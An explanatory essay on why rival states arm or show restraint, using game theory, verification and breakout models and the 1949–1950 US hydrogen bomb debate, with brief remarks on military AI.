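# Military AI and the acquisition of dangerous weapons: how rival states decide between arming and restraint

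## Why states acquire dangerous weapons, and what restraint requires

Most states arm most of the time, and agreements to stop are uncommon. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of global output, or roughly $2.7 trillion. Much of that money buys things that don't trouble neighbouring states. Some of it buys weapons that a state wants only because a rival might get them first, and would gladly see abolished everywhere, including in its own arsenal. Scholars of international relations have long studied when governments acquire such weapons and when they hold back. Artificial intelligence is now part of this problem. Armies build it into weapons, staffs use it to plan and buy, and some researchers want rival states to limit it as they once limited missiles.

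*Dangerous hardware* here means weapons, and the factories, materials and computers used to make or operate them, whose possession by one state seriously threatens others or risks a catastrophe. The definition includes factories because a hall of uranium centrifuges can worry a neighbouring state more than the warhead it might one day supply. Including them also makes the definition less precise, because almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*.

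*Restraint* means a state's choice not to acquire, or to limit, a capability it could have. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, includes not only treaties but also custom, non-binding declarations and tacit understandings. A state can also act alone, as Germany did during the First World War when it withdrew its saw-backed bayonet after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German soldier they found carrying one.

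*Mutual assessment* means the judgements that rival states form about each other's capabilities, intentions and compliance by any means available, including spies, satellites, inspectors, newspapers and guesswork.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the standard account of why restraint is hard. A *security dilemma* exists when the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so that both arm. Bars on a householder's windows don't threaten the neighbours, but a navy built for defence can also be used to attack. Britain before 1914 needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a fleet of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a powerful navy, British ministers concluded that it could only be a weapon against them. Jervis agrees that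 the German navy was an anti-British instrument, but he thinks the British tended to forget that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy.

States can acquire dangerous weapons without being greedy, and are more likely to do so when their leaders cannot imagine how they look to other states. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate in 1949 that any nation claiming the NATO treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty counted as evidence of Soviet aggression.

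The security dilemma varies in strength. Where defending is easier than attacking, a state can restore its safety by buying less than its rival did, and the arms spiral dies out. Where the weapons that protect a country differ from those that could invade one, a peaceful government can show its intentions through what it buys, such as fortresses, which cannot be used to invade. Similarly, the submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s could not be used to hunt other submarines, so one side could build more of them without threatening the other side's. Most weapons are harder to classify. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the wars spent much of their time trying to sort offensive weapons from defensive ones, and agreed on little beyond heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns.

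Making a rival less secure may deter it, and *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) argues, following the scholar Charles Glaser, that arming can be the rational choice even when the rival will arm in response. The damage comes from that response. German interest in poison gas during the First World War grew partly out of fear of French work on it. Both armies ended up with a weapon that added to their soldiers' suffering and gave neither a significant advantage.

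### Arms races and ordinary modernisation

People often call all of this an arms race, usually too loosely. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, reserved the term for a progressive, competitive increase in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, driven by conflicting purposes or mutual fears. Each side must be arming in response to the other. Huntington therefore excludes the US naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s, which was apparently unrelated to any other power's shipbuilding. Governments also buy arms to keep factories open, or because old equipment wears out.

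In 1979, Michael Wallace put numbers on the difference between an arms race and ordinary growth in military spending. Spending historically grows by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it grows by more than 10%, sometimes by 20 or 25%, in two countries at once because of their rivalry. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applies this test to military AI and finds no arms race. One independent estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. The defence analyst Paul Scharre has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the share is roughly 1%, and described an "adoption competition" over which military can absorb the technology.

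That evidence is weaker than it looks. Wallace's test concerns growth, and a small share of a large budget can grow very fast without noticeably changing the total. AI is also harder to count than battleships. Some scholars have given up on the term "arms race" altogether. According to War on the Rocks, the strategist Colin Gray reviewed 25 years of work, including his own widely used definition, and concluded that nobody could define an arms race usefully. Politicians still talk of a race, however, and Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has called military AI one in which "speed wins".

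Whether competition in military AI is called an arms race matters little for restraint, because a security dilemma can arise without abnormal military spending. Two armies can each automate a little more of the fighting every year, because each fears being slower than the other, while both budgets follow their usual trend.

### Two games

In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. He reasoned that if Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off than before. Nicholson recommended building. Jervis noticed that Nicholson never considered the possibility that neither side would build.

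Restoring the missing option gives four outcomes, and much depends on how each government ranks them. Jervis uses only rankings. The illustrative numbers below keep the same order and show the arithmetic. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

Suppose first that both governments would most like to be the only one armed. Each values arming alone at 4, joint restraint at 3, joint arming at 2, and holding back alone at 0. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

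| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 0 by not arming. So A arms whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 2 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had held back.

Now suppose both governments prefer joint restraint to any other outcome, perhaps because the weapon is ruinously expensive or frightening to own. Joint restraint is now worth 4 to each, arming alone is worth 3, and the other values are unchanged. This is an *assurance game*. Jervis uses Rousseau's version, the stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if everyone stays at their post, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others lose the stag.

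| Assurance game | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best move now depends on the probability *p* it assigns to B holding back. On average, holding back is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*), or 4*p*, to A, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is therefore at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

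This is a high threshold for two governments that want exactly the same thing. A state that thinks its rival is, say, 60% likely to hold back should still arm. If the rival suspects the state is reasoning this way, it will also think the state less likely to hold back.

The threshold is high because a state gets 0 if it is the only one without the weapon. If that payoff rises to 1, holding back is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), so the condition becomes 1 + 3*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, and even odds that the rival will hold back are enough. If it rises to 2, a state loses nothing by waiting. Jervis stresses that a country that can survive being cheated need not guess what its rival will do, because it can watch and then decide. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until a troublemaker on the Continent revealed its intentions before reacting. Austria had strong powers on its borders and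 would have been in grave danger by then, so it wanted to police other states' politics in advance.

A government may also not know which game it is in, because it knows its own ranking of the outcomes but has to guess its rival's. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to play down what it would gain by exploiting the other side, but a state that plans to exploit its rival would say the same thing. States therefore have to judge each other by evidence that is harder to fake than words.

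### Detection, breakout and the response window

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by arming even if it is certain that its rival will hold back, because arming yields a payoff of 4 and restraint yields 3. Restraint therefore requires something that changes the payoffs, and the usual candidate is the chance of getting caught.

Suppose that A and B agree to hold back, and that each will keep to the agreement unless it catches the other cheating. With probability *d* the victim catches the cheating in time and arms as well, which leaves the cheat with 2. Otherwise the cheat gets its 4. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d* on average, and keeping the agreement is worth 3. Restraint pays when

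3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, that is, when *d* ≥ 1/2.

So neither side needs to trust the other, and neither needs certainty. A coin's chance of discovery is enough with these payoffs.

*Verification* is the agreed or accepted means by which the parties check that a limit is kept, and it is meant to raise *d*. It may involve inspectors or rely on a state's own satellites, sensors and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means. *Breakout* is a secret or sudden move past an agreed limit to gain an advantage. The *response window* is the time between detecting a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond.

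The window matters because *d* is the chance of catching a cheat in time. Suppose a state notices 80% of violations, but only half of those early enough to respond. Then *d* is 0.4, cheating is worth 3.2, and the agreement fails despite good intelligence. If the state could react faster, so that three quarters of its discoveries came early enough, *d* would rise to 0.6 and cheating would be worth only 2.8. The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, likewise says verification should detect any militarily significant violation before a party's security is in jeopardy. That was easy for battleships, which took years to build, but in one model of a possible agreement on advanced AI, the window is a matter of months.

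The detection rate needed for restraint also depends on the stakes. If the weapon is decisive, so that being the only state to have it is worth 12 instead of 4, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 12(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, and the rival must catch at least nine cheats in ten. Jervis suggests lowering the stakes by breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see at each step whether the other has kept its word, and gains little from a single betrayal.

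The argument so far assumes that the injured state responds. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who still expects to come out ahead. A year later he wrote more bluntly that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). The same is true in the game. If the victim hesitates and a detected cheat gets 2.5 rather than 2, the *d* needed to deter cheating rises from a half to two thirds. If the cheat gets more than 3, no rate of detection will deter it.

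The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the agreement and the process around it. Part of the difficulty is that it is rarely obvious whether an activity is a violation. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group working on nuclear reductions, lists whether an activity is illegal among the basic questions about verification, alongside whether anyone can detect it.

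### Why agreements are rare

If a moderate chance of discovery can sustain an agreement, arms control ought to be common. Coe and Vaynman offer the most developed explanation of why it is not.

1. Arming is expensive, and it mostly serves to shift bargains between states. The two sides could settle on the same bargain without the expense, so there is nearly always some deal that both would prefer to arming.
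2. Fear of secret cheating cannot be what stops them. A state that wants to prove its good faith can let the other side in to look.
3. A deal holds only if the chance of detection is high enough to outweigh the temptation to cheat. The temptation grows with the speed of arming and with the advantage it brings. Detection gets harder when the weapon is small or resembles something civilian.
4. Sometimes a state can see enough from outside, and a deal needs no inspectors.
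5. Where it cannot, the other side has to open its bases and factories. Visitors who come to count missiles also learn where the doors are, how good the radar is and how low the stocks have run, and they can use all of this in a war or an arms race.
6. If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the most access that is safe for the other, there is no deal to be had.

The clash between inspection good enough to reveal cheating and the secrets that such inspection gives away is the *transparency–security trade-off*.

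The mathematics behind the argument resembles the detection game, with time added. In each period a state can pay a cost *k* for a chance λ of acquiring the weapon. A failed attempt has a probability τ of coming to light. Let *S* be the surplus that the deal creates, *G* the advantage of having the weapon over being caught and punished, and δ (a number below 1) the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one. A deal without inspectors is possible if and only if

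δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is what a cheat can expect to lose, since the rival withdraws its side of the bargain once the weapon appears or the attempt is discovered. The right side is what the cheat can expect to gain, minus the cost of trying. Inspectors raise τ, but they may also raise what the inspecting state could gain by attacking, and a second condition caps that gain. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the access that raises *d* to 1/2 also teaches the inspecting state enough to make an attack worth more than 3. Then the inspecting state will break the agreement, and its rival, foreseeing this, will refuse to admit inspectors.

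Coe and Vaynman's main model implies that if inspection gave away nothing useful, a deal would always be possible, however decisive the weapon and however slow the victim's response. A slow state is just as slow without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing one. This probably doesn't show that the response window is irrelevant, because the model lets only one side arm and keeps each period short, so a cheat cannot get far before the other side can react. A state that has shelved its own programme to honour an agreement starts from behind if the rival breaks out. An appendix extends the model to let both sides arm, and the main results survive, but the window still matters where a single hidden step could decide the outcome.

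The historical evidence is best for the years between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties capped large warships without providing for inspectors. Shipyards are hard to hide, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long "from one source or another". Limits on aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspection. Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and inspectors would have shown France how little Britain could do to protect it. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Huntington's essay listing thirteen arms races since 1840 also suggests that naval weapons are easier to limit. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted it in 1987, the editors identified three races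 that had ended in arms control, all of them naval.

Iraq after 1991 is a severe case of the trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that hid the programmes also protected him, inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he slept, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while trying to overthrow him. High-level American officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened, though the claim about the war is a large one to rest on a single motive.

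They also note that the three rivalries they study, these two and the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much arming the trade-off caused.

The main objection is that governments can design inspections to reveal less, and the best example comes from the article itself. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, which travelled on mobile launchers and could evade satellites at night. The Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept the proposal either, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into their most sensitive plants. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for access to a single production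 site, with a sensor at the exit that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Both sides signed the INF Treaty knowing that some cheating could go undetected, since a *d* of 1/2 is much easier to achieve than a *d* of 1.

Coe and Vaynman describe other ways to ease the trade-off. Better sensors let a state see more from outside. A neutral monitor could report only whether a party is complying, but both sides would have to believe that nobody had infiltrated it, which is harder to believe after Iraq. States can also limit inspections to the least sensitive sites. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, opened reactors and centrifuge plants to inspectors but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives.

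So engineers and negotiators seem able to ease the trade-off sometimes. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a deal wherever the trade-off is mild enough, but it makes the theory harder to test. According to the memoirs and Politburo records, the Soviet leadership came to see inspection as tolerable when it decided that its generals were hiding waste and incompetence rather than military secrets, not because of better sensors. The second round also began in the year Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), gives such changes more weight. According to the New Books Network's summary, uncertainty after a change of leader or during unrest can itself make an agreement possible.

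Arms control agreements may also be rare for simpler reasons. CNAS treats a weapon's military value as the most important influence on whether states want to limit it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) says governments seek disarmament, stability and advantage from arms talks, and a government seeking advantage may prefer no deal to an even one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that officials fear looking eager, in case the other side demands more in an unrelated dispute. Coe and Vaynman would reply that even a state bent on superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. They may be right, but SIPRI's introduction to Allan Krass's book on verification warned that arguments about verification often conceal arguments about whether arms control is desirable, so an official who objects to inspectors may simply want the missiles.

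### Four questions, and where AI comes in

The games and the theory suggest what to ask of any particular case:

- What did each side stand to gain by arming?
- What could it see of the other?
- How long did it have to respond?
- Who or what did the planning?

The last question is included because people like Nicholson draw up the list of options before a government chooses from it, and the government won't choose an option they leave out.

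Artificial intelligence can affect each of these. It can be the weapon, as in a drone that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such a weapon changes both what a state gains by arming and how long a rival has to respond. AI can also do the planning and buying that ministries and general staffs used to do. It can advise the people who decide, and either repeat Nicholson's omission or point it out. A state can use it to hide a secret programme while a rival uses it to search for one, and whether *d* falls or rises will depend on which of them benefits more.

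States may also try to limit AI itself. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) collects papers on how competition between the United States and China over such systems might affect international stability. Coe and Vaynman expected cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships, which are large physical objects that are easy to distinguish from civilian ones. A trained AI model resembles a cyber weapon in that it is a computer file. The data centres that produce it are more like shipyards, except that most of them do civilian work.

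## The hydrogen bomb: a proposal for restraint that was refused, 1949–1950

On September 23, 1949, President Harry Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. On January 31, 1950, he announced that the United States would work on the hydrogen bomb, which physicists expected to be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Between those dates, the government's senior scientific advisers recommended against building the hydrogen bomb, and two of them proposed a mutual pledge with the Soviet Union that would have needed no inspectors. There is no sign that any American official studied that proposal, and nobody presented it to Moscow.

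### From research idea to urgent choice

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. A hydrogen bomb, which American physicists then called the "Super", fuses light nuclei, mainly those of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Fusion needs a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees, so the physicists planned to ignite the deuterium with an atomic bomb. Deuterium cost cents per gram, compared with hundreds of dollars for the explosive in an atomic bomb. A designer who could ignite it could make the explosion larger by adding more, limited only by what a plane or ship could carry.

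Hardly anyone was working on the hydrogen bomb in 1949. According to *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), three senior physicists spent a combined eleven months on it from 1947 to 1949. On August 23, 1949, Edward Teller, its most consistent advocate, put it last on his list of topics for a weapons meeting. Within days the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, and in September an American plane detected the radioactive debris over the North Pacific.

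Physicists had repeatedly predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb about five years after Hiroshima. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed American bombs, had nevertheless planned on the Soviets having one in 1952. Its associate director, John Manley, now told the staff that American ignorance of Soviet work was "so nearly complete" that they should stop assuming any timetable for it.

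With little evidence of Soviet plans, Americans reasoned from Soviet motives. On October 10 the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union had every incentive to build the Super, or hydrogen bomb. They argued that it would struggle to match American output of ordinary atomic bombs and that it had Pyotr Kapitza, an authority on the light elements. A week later McMahon warned the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that made American nuclear weapons, that the Soviets might have given the Super top priority.

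This guess was right. The weapons physicist Herbert York (1975), in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, writes that both countries began high-priority programmes in late 1949 or early 1950, after several years of study in each. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Soviet scientists knew of the possibility of a hydrogen bomb from their own work, from American public statements and from the spy Klaus Fuchs. He found no evidence that Stalin's government ever hesitated.

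### The advisers' report

The Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers under J. Robert Oppenheimer, asking whether the country would use a Super if it had one and whether the weapon would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. The officers the committee consulted had no settled view. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the weapon's main value would be psychological.

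Eight members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington on the last weekend of October. Their report (General Advisory Committee, 1949) called for more uranium and plutonium, atomic weapons for the battlefield, and continued work on the "booster", an atomic bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to improve its efficiency. They gave a concerted effort a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years, but none of them endorsed making that effort.

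Six of the eight, among them Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex saying that a super bomb "should never be produced". It could devastate hundreds of square miles, so using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians. Because there was no limit on its size, it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also feared that even a few explosions might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. In reply to the objection that Soviet scientists might build one anyway, the six argued that an American programme would not deter them, and that if the Soviet Union ever used a super bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. They believed that by holding back, the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war.

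The weakest part of the case for restraint was the hope that the Soviets would follow an American example. Over lunch that Saturday, Oppenheimer told Alvarez that if the United States did not build the bomb, the Soviets would not either. Secretary of State Dean Acheson heard the argument from Oppenheimer and Conant and could not see why anyone should believe it. Bundy, who admired both men, agrees that neither ever gave a solid reason. But the military argument doesn't depend on Soviet restraint. If atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Super, a state could hold back alone and lose little, and restraint is easiest under that condition in the games of the previous section.

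Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and the physicist I. I. Rabi wrote a separate annex. They had favoured going ahead on the Saturday but changed their minds by the Sunday. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", which was harsher language than the majority used, but their proposal was more cautious. They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop or build such weapons. Under their proposal, the United States would hold back if the Soviet Union did.

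### A pledge without inspectors

In 1946 the United States had proposed an international authority to control atomic energy, and the Soviet Union had rejected it increasingly sharply. It would not accept any plan that sent foreigners into Soviet laboratories. Fermi and Rabi avoided this problem by relying on the need to test the weapon. The whole committee agreed that theory could not settle whether a design would work, and that experiments short of exploding one would not add much. A working model might take many tests. A state that wanted a reliable Super therefore had to test one, and other states could detect an explosion that size from outside the country, as the Americans had just done with a far smaller one.

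Their proposal therefore escaped the transparency–security trade-off almost entirely. The chance of detection was high, and neither side had to open a single building.

They addressed cheating in one sentence, which said that the existing atomic stockpile was an adequate means of retaliation if another country produced or used a Super. A violation would be serious but tolerable, because the United States could deter an attack with the weapons it already had while it built its own Super.

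Fermi and Rabi wrote the annex at the end of a rushed weekend, and their proposal has gaps. The pledge covered development as well as testing, but other countries could detect only a test, so one country's laboratories could secretly do everything short of that while an honest rival did nothing. Galison and Bernstein also point out that making American restraint conditional on Soviet restraint implies that the United States would need the Super if the Soviet Union had it, yet the annex treats atomic bombs as a sufficient response to a Soviet Super. Fermi and Rabi never explained how both could be true.

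Bundy's later version of the idea closes the first gap. It would ban only thermonuclear tests and let both sides continue theoretical work, so that neither fell far behind. The ban would still have needed a line between forbidden and permitted tests, because a boosted fission bomb also burns fusion fuel, and the Americans already planned to test one in 1951 with the committee's approval.

### The case for building it

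Supporters and opponents of the weapon agreed on a good deal. The memorandum that the Commission's chairman sent to Truman in November (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs, Foreign Economic Policy*) lists technical premises that all five commissioners accepted. They agreed that the Super had a better than even chance of working and would take at least three years. They also agreed that Soviet scientists knew the ideas and could probably build one in a comparable time, and that the United States could expect to detect the first Soviet test.

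Lewis Strauss, one of the five, thought the danger was nearer. Strauss (1949) wrote in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* that the Soviet programme might have begun years earlier and be "well along to completion". Teller had told his colleagues in October that Soviet progress was at least comparable to American progress and perhaps faster.

The next premise was that American restraint would not change what Moscow did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) asserted this in a sentence, without giving reasons. Strauss argued that "a government of atheists" would not respond to a moral example, and that the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation. He also warned that if the United States renounced the weapon and changed its mind during a crisis, Moscow might read the reversal as a sign of hostile intent.

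The decision then depended on how bad it would be if only the Soviet Union had the Super. The Joint Chiefs called that "intolerable", again without much argument. *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*, a long letter, is the fullest attempt to show why. McMahon estimated that one Super might destroy a thousand square miles, which would otherwise take about 143 atomic bombs. He argued that an attacker could use half a dozen Supers on the largest industrial areas, freeing hundreds of atomic bombs for use against air and sea bases and leaving the victim little to strike back with. He also saw an apparent contradiction in the committee's position, asking why it singled out the Super for special horror if the weapon would accomplish no more than atomic bombs.

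Geography provides part of an answer. Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and McMahon conceded that his opponents could find just two or three Soviet cities big enough to justify a Super. The commissioners agreed that a ship could bring a bomb of any size to the American coast. The weapon might therefore add little to the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union, but greatly increase the damage it could suffer from a Soviet attack. If so, Washington had more to gain than Moscow from a world without Supers. That is a reason to seek an agreement, but not a reason for a country to hold back alone.

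The Joint Chiefs had a strong case against unilateral renunciation. They compared a world in which both sides had the weapon with one in which only the Soviet Union had it, and preferred the first. Like the British memorandum on the Seistan railway, their paper left out the option of neither side building.

McMahon did address the mutual pledge, which he called "a mere paper pledge". He argued that one secretly made atomic bomb could ignite a Super, and that dozens of small hidden reactors could produce the tritium, a form of hydrogen, to help ignite it. Informants had told him that distant instruments would not detect burnt fusion fuel, though he admitted that the blast of a full-scale test could hardly go unnoticed. His best point was that it would be no use learning that the Soviets had nearly acquired the weapon if the Americans were by then too far behind to catch up.

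Even Gordon Dean and Strauss, two commissioners who favoured development, recommended first approaching Moscow in secret about the control of weapons of mass destruction, with development to follow if that failed. Dean wanted to tell the Kremlin plainly that the United States did not wish to build the Super. Strauss's own letter to Truman sixteen days later omitted the proposal to approach Moscow.

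### Seven minutes

The Commission split three to two against the Super, with Lilienthal in the majority. Truman appointed Acheson, Lilienthal and the defence secretary, Louis Johnson, to advise him. The three met only twice, because after a stormy first session Acheson thought it wiser to meet the other two separately. By January 19 Truman had decided that the Joint Chiefs' paper "made good sense". When the committee met him on January 31, he asked whether the Russians could build the Super. They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice but to go ahead. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and he did not read the supporting analysis.

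In the mildly worded *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the Commission to "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, he asked only for a study of whether the weapon was technically feasible. The three advisers had also recommended a general review of policy, which became the National Security Council's *NSC 68*. The review's terms of reference included the question of whether a programme to establish feasibility would prejudge the larger decisions. Acheson already thought that a successful demonstration would lead promptly to manufacture. In early March, Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

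Bundy blames secrecy more than any other procedural cause for the failure to consider the Fermi–Rabi idea. George Kennan, head of policy planning at the State Department, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had, although the claim that cheating would be bearable depended on that number. As late as 1947, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States did not have a single bomb assembled and ready for use. The advisers respected the rules of secrecy and went home after their meeting, while Teller, Lawrence and Strauss lobbied. Staff officials kept to their own agencies' agendas, and the proposal mixed physics with diplomacy. Oppenheimer understood it, but he warned Kennan that any plan looser than the one of 1946 would provoke too much dissent to be ready in time. A more fundamental cause was the mood that winter, when Truman and Acheson took Soviet duplicity for granted.

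### The last moment before the first test

A limit on testing can prevent a new weapon only if it starts before the first successful test. After that test, the state that conducted it knows its design works and can build copies without another detectable explosion, and its rival knows the weapon is possible.

In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which a small atomic explosion could ignite an arbitrarily large fusion explosion, and the government scheduled a test, code-named Mike, for November 1952. Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the Second World War, saw that the chance for restraint was about to disappear and pressed Acheson to postpone the test. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that he also sat on a panel of disarmament consultants with Oppenheimer and Allen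 Dulles of the CIA. The panel urged the government not to go ahead with the test. It had sought Bundy as its executive secretary, so his later essay is partly a participant's account.

Bush and Oppenheimer also wanted to delay the test because they expected Soviet scientists to learn a lot from its fallout. According to research in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the debris could have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel burns under strong compression, and British scientists learned the same thing from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. The British case shows what a good laboratory can learn from fallout, but it isn't evidence of what Soviet laboratories found in 1952.

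Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at wartime Los Alamos, also asked for a postponement that September, in a letter that Wellerstein (2012) reproduces in *Bethe Argues Against MIKE Test*. Acheson would not try to stop a project with so much technical success and political support behind it. No one asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. When someone suggested waiting until after the presidential election, Truman thought that would let politics into a matter of national security.

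### How much time was at risk

The tests that followed give a rough measure of what restraint might have cost. The dates and yields are York's.

| Date | Test | Yield | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | Mike (US) | 10 megatons | First true superbomb |
| November 1952 | King (US) | 500 kilotons | Very large bomb using fission alone |
| August 12, 1953 | "Joe 4" (USSR) | A few hundred kilotons | Partly thermonuclear, not a superbomb |
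| March 1, 1954 | Bravo (US) | 15 megatons | Superbomb adaptable to aircraft |
| November 1955 | First Soviet superbomb | A few megatons | Probably a design like Teller and Ulam's |

The Soviet Union tested a superbomb three years after the American Mike test and almost 21 months after the American Bravo test. Mike weighed about 80 tons and was not a weapon. Planners expected to need some 18 months after a successful test to stockpile usable bombs.

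York asks what would have happened if the United States had held back in 1950 and the Soviet Union had not. He assumes that Joe 4, the Soviet test of August 1953, would have set off a crash programme in the United States. Truman's order led to the Mike test in 33 months, and a similar interval after Joe 4 would have put the American test in the spring of 1956. York thinks better computers and the results of the booster tests might have brought it forward to September 1955. If the Soviets had still tested their superbomb in November 1955, the Americans would have been between two months ahead and five months behind. York calls this the worst plausible case. He thinks the Soviets would more likely have taken until 1957 or 1958 without Mike to show them that a much better design existed.

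A few months would hardly have mattered, since a state typically needs several years to go from a prototype to a significant number of weapons. The Americans would also have had King, a bomb at least as powerful as Joe 4, and a much larger atomic stockpile. Strauss believed that a late start would have left the United States at the mercy of the Soviet Union, but Bundy calls that "almost surely nonsense", and York's figures seem to support Bundy.

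A worse case than York's is possible, however, because his assumes that Joe 4 would have served as a warning. Suppose Soviet designers had skipped that test and gone straight to a superbomb in November 1955. An American programme that began then and took 33 months would have finished in August 1958, and McMahon's question about what good a late warning would do would have had some force. A state that meant to break a pledge would have had good reason to avoid a revealing intermediate test. But avoiding tests would also have made it harder to arrive at a working design, and theoretical work in the United States would have shortened the gap.

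### Whether a chance was missed

York puts the odds that restraint would have led to a lasting limit at much less than even. He still thinks the attempt was worth a small risk, partly because delay might have left the question to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were both more interested in arms limitation than their predecessors. Wellerstein also thinks the United States could have done well without the crash programme of 1950. Bundy talks of a missed opportunity, but he thinks Truman decided correctly on the choice in front of him, since any president who renounced the bomb would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviets had then seemed to produce one. He complains that nobody offered Stalin a test ban, but he doesn't claim that Stalin would have accepted one.

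Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, thought that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on regardless. His judgement is hard to reconcile with the majority's hope of leading by example, but it is weaker evidence against the pledge, which required Stalin only to believe that the Americans would detect a test and respond to it.

Stalin had another reason to refuse. The pledge would have left the United States with its lead in atomic bombs and closed off the field in which the Soviet Union might hope to catch up. The American stockpile made Soviet cheating bearable for Washington, but it also made the bargain a poor one for Moscow. An offer in 1950 would therefore probably have failed, though making it would have risked little. Even the weapon's supporters put an American Super about two years off, and theoretical work could have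 continued during the talks. Unless the Soviets were as close to a Super as Strauss and McMahon feared, a refusal would have left Truman with the same choice he faced on January 31, a few months later and with a better case to put to the public.

### The four questions

The main benefit of arming, for each side, was that it would not be the only one without the hydrogen bomb. American advisers disagreed about how much that mattered, given that the United States already had a stockpile of atomic bombs.

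The United States could detect a Soviet test but could learn almost nothing about the Soviet program before one. The Soviet Union could follow the American program through a spy's reports and American public statements.
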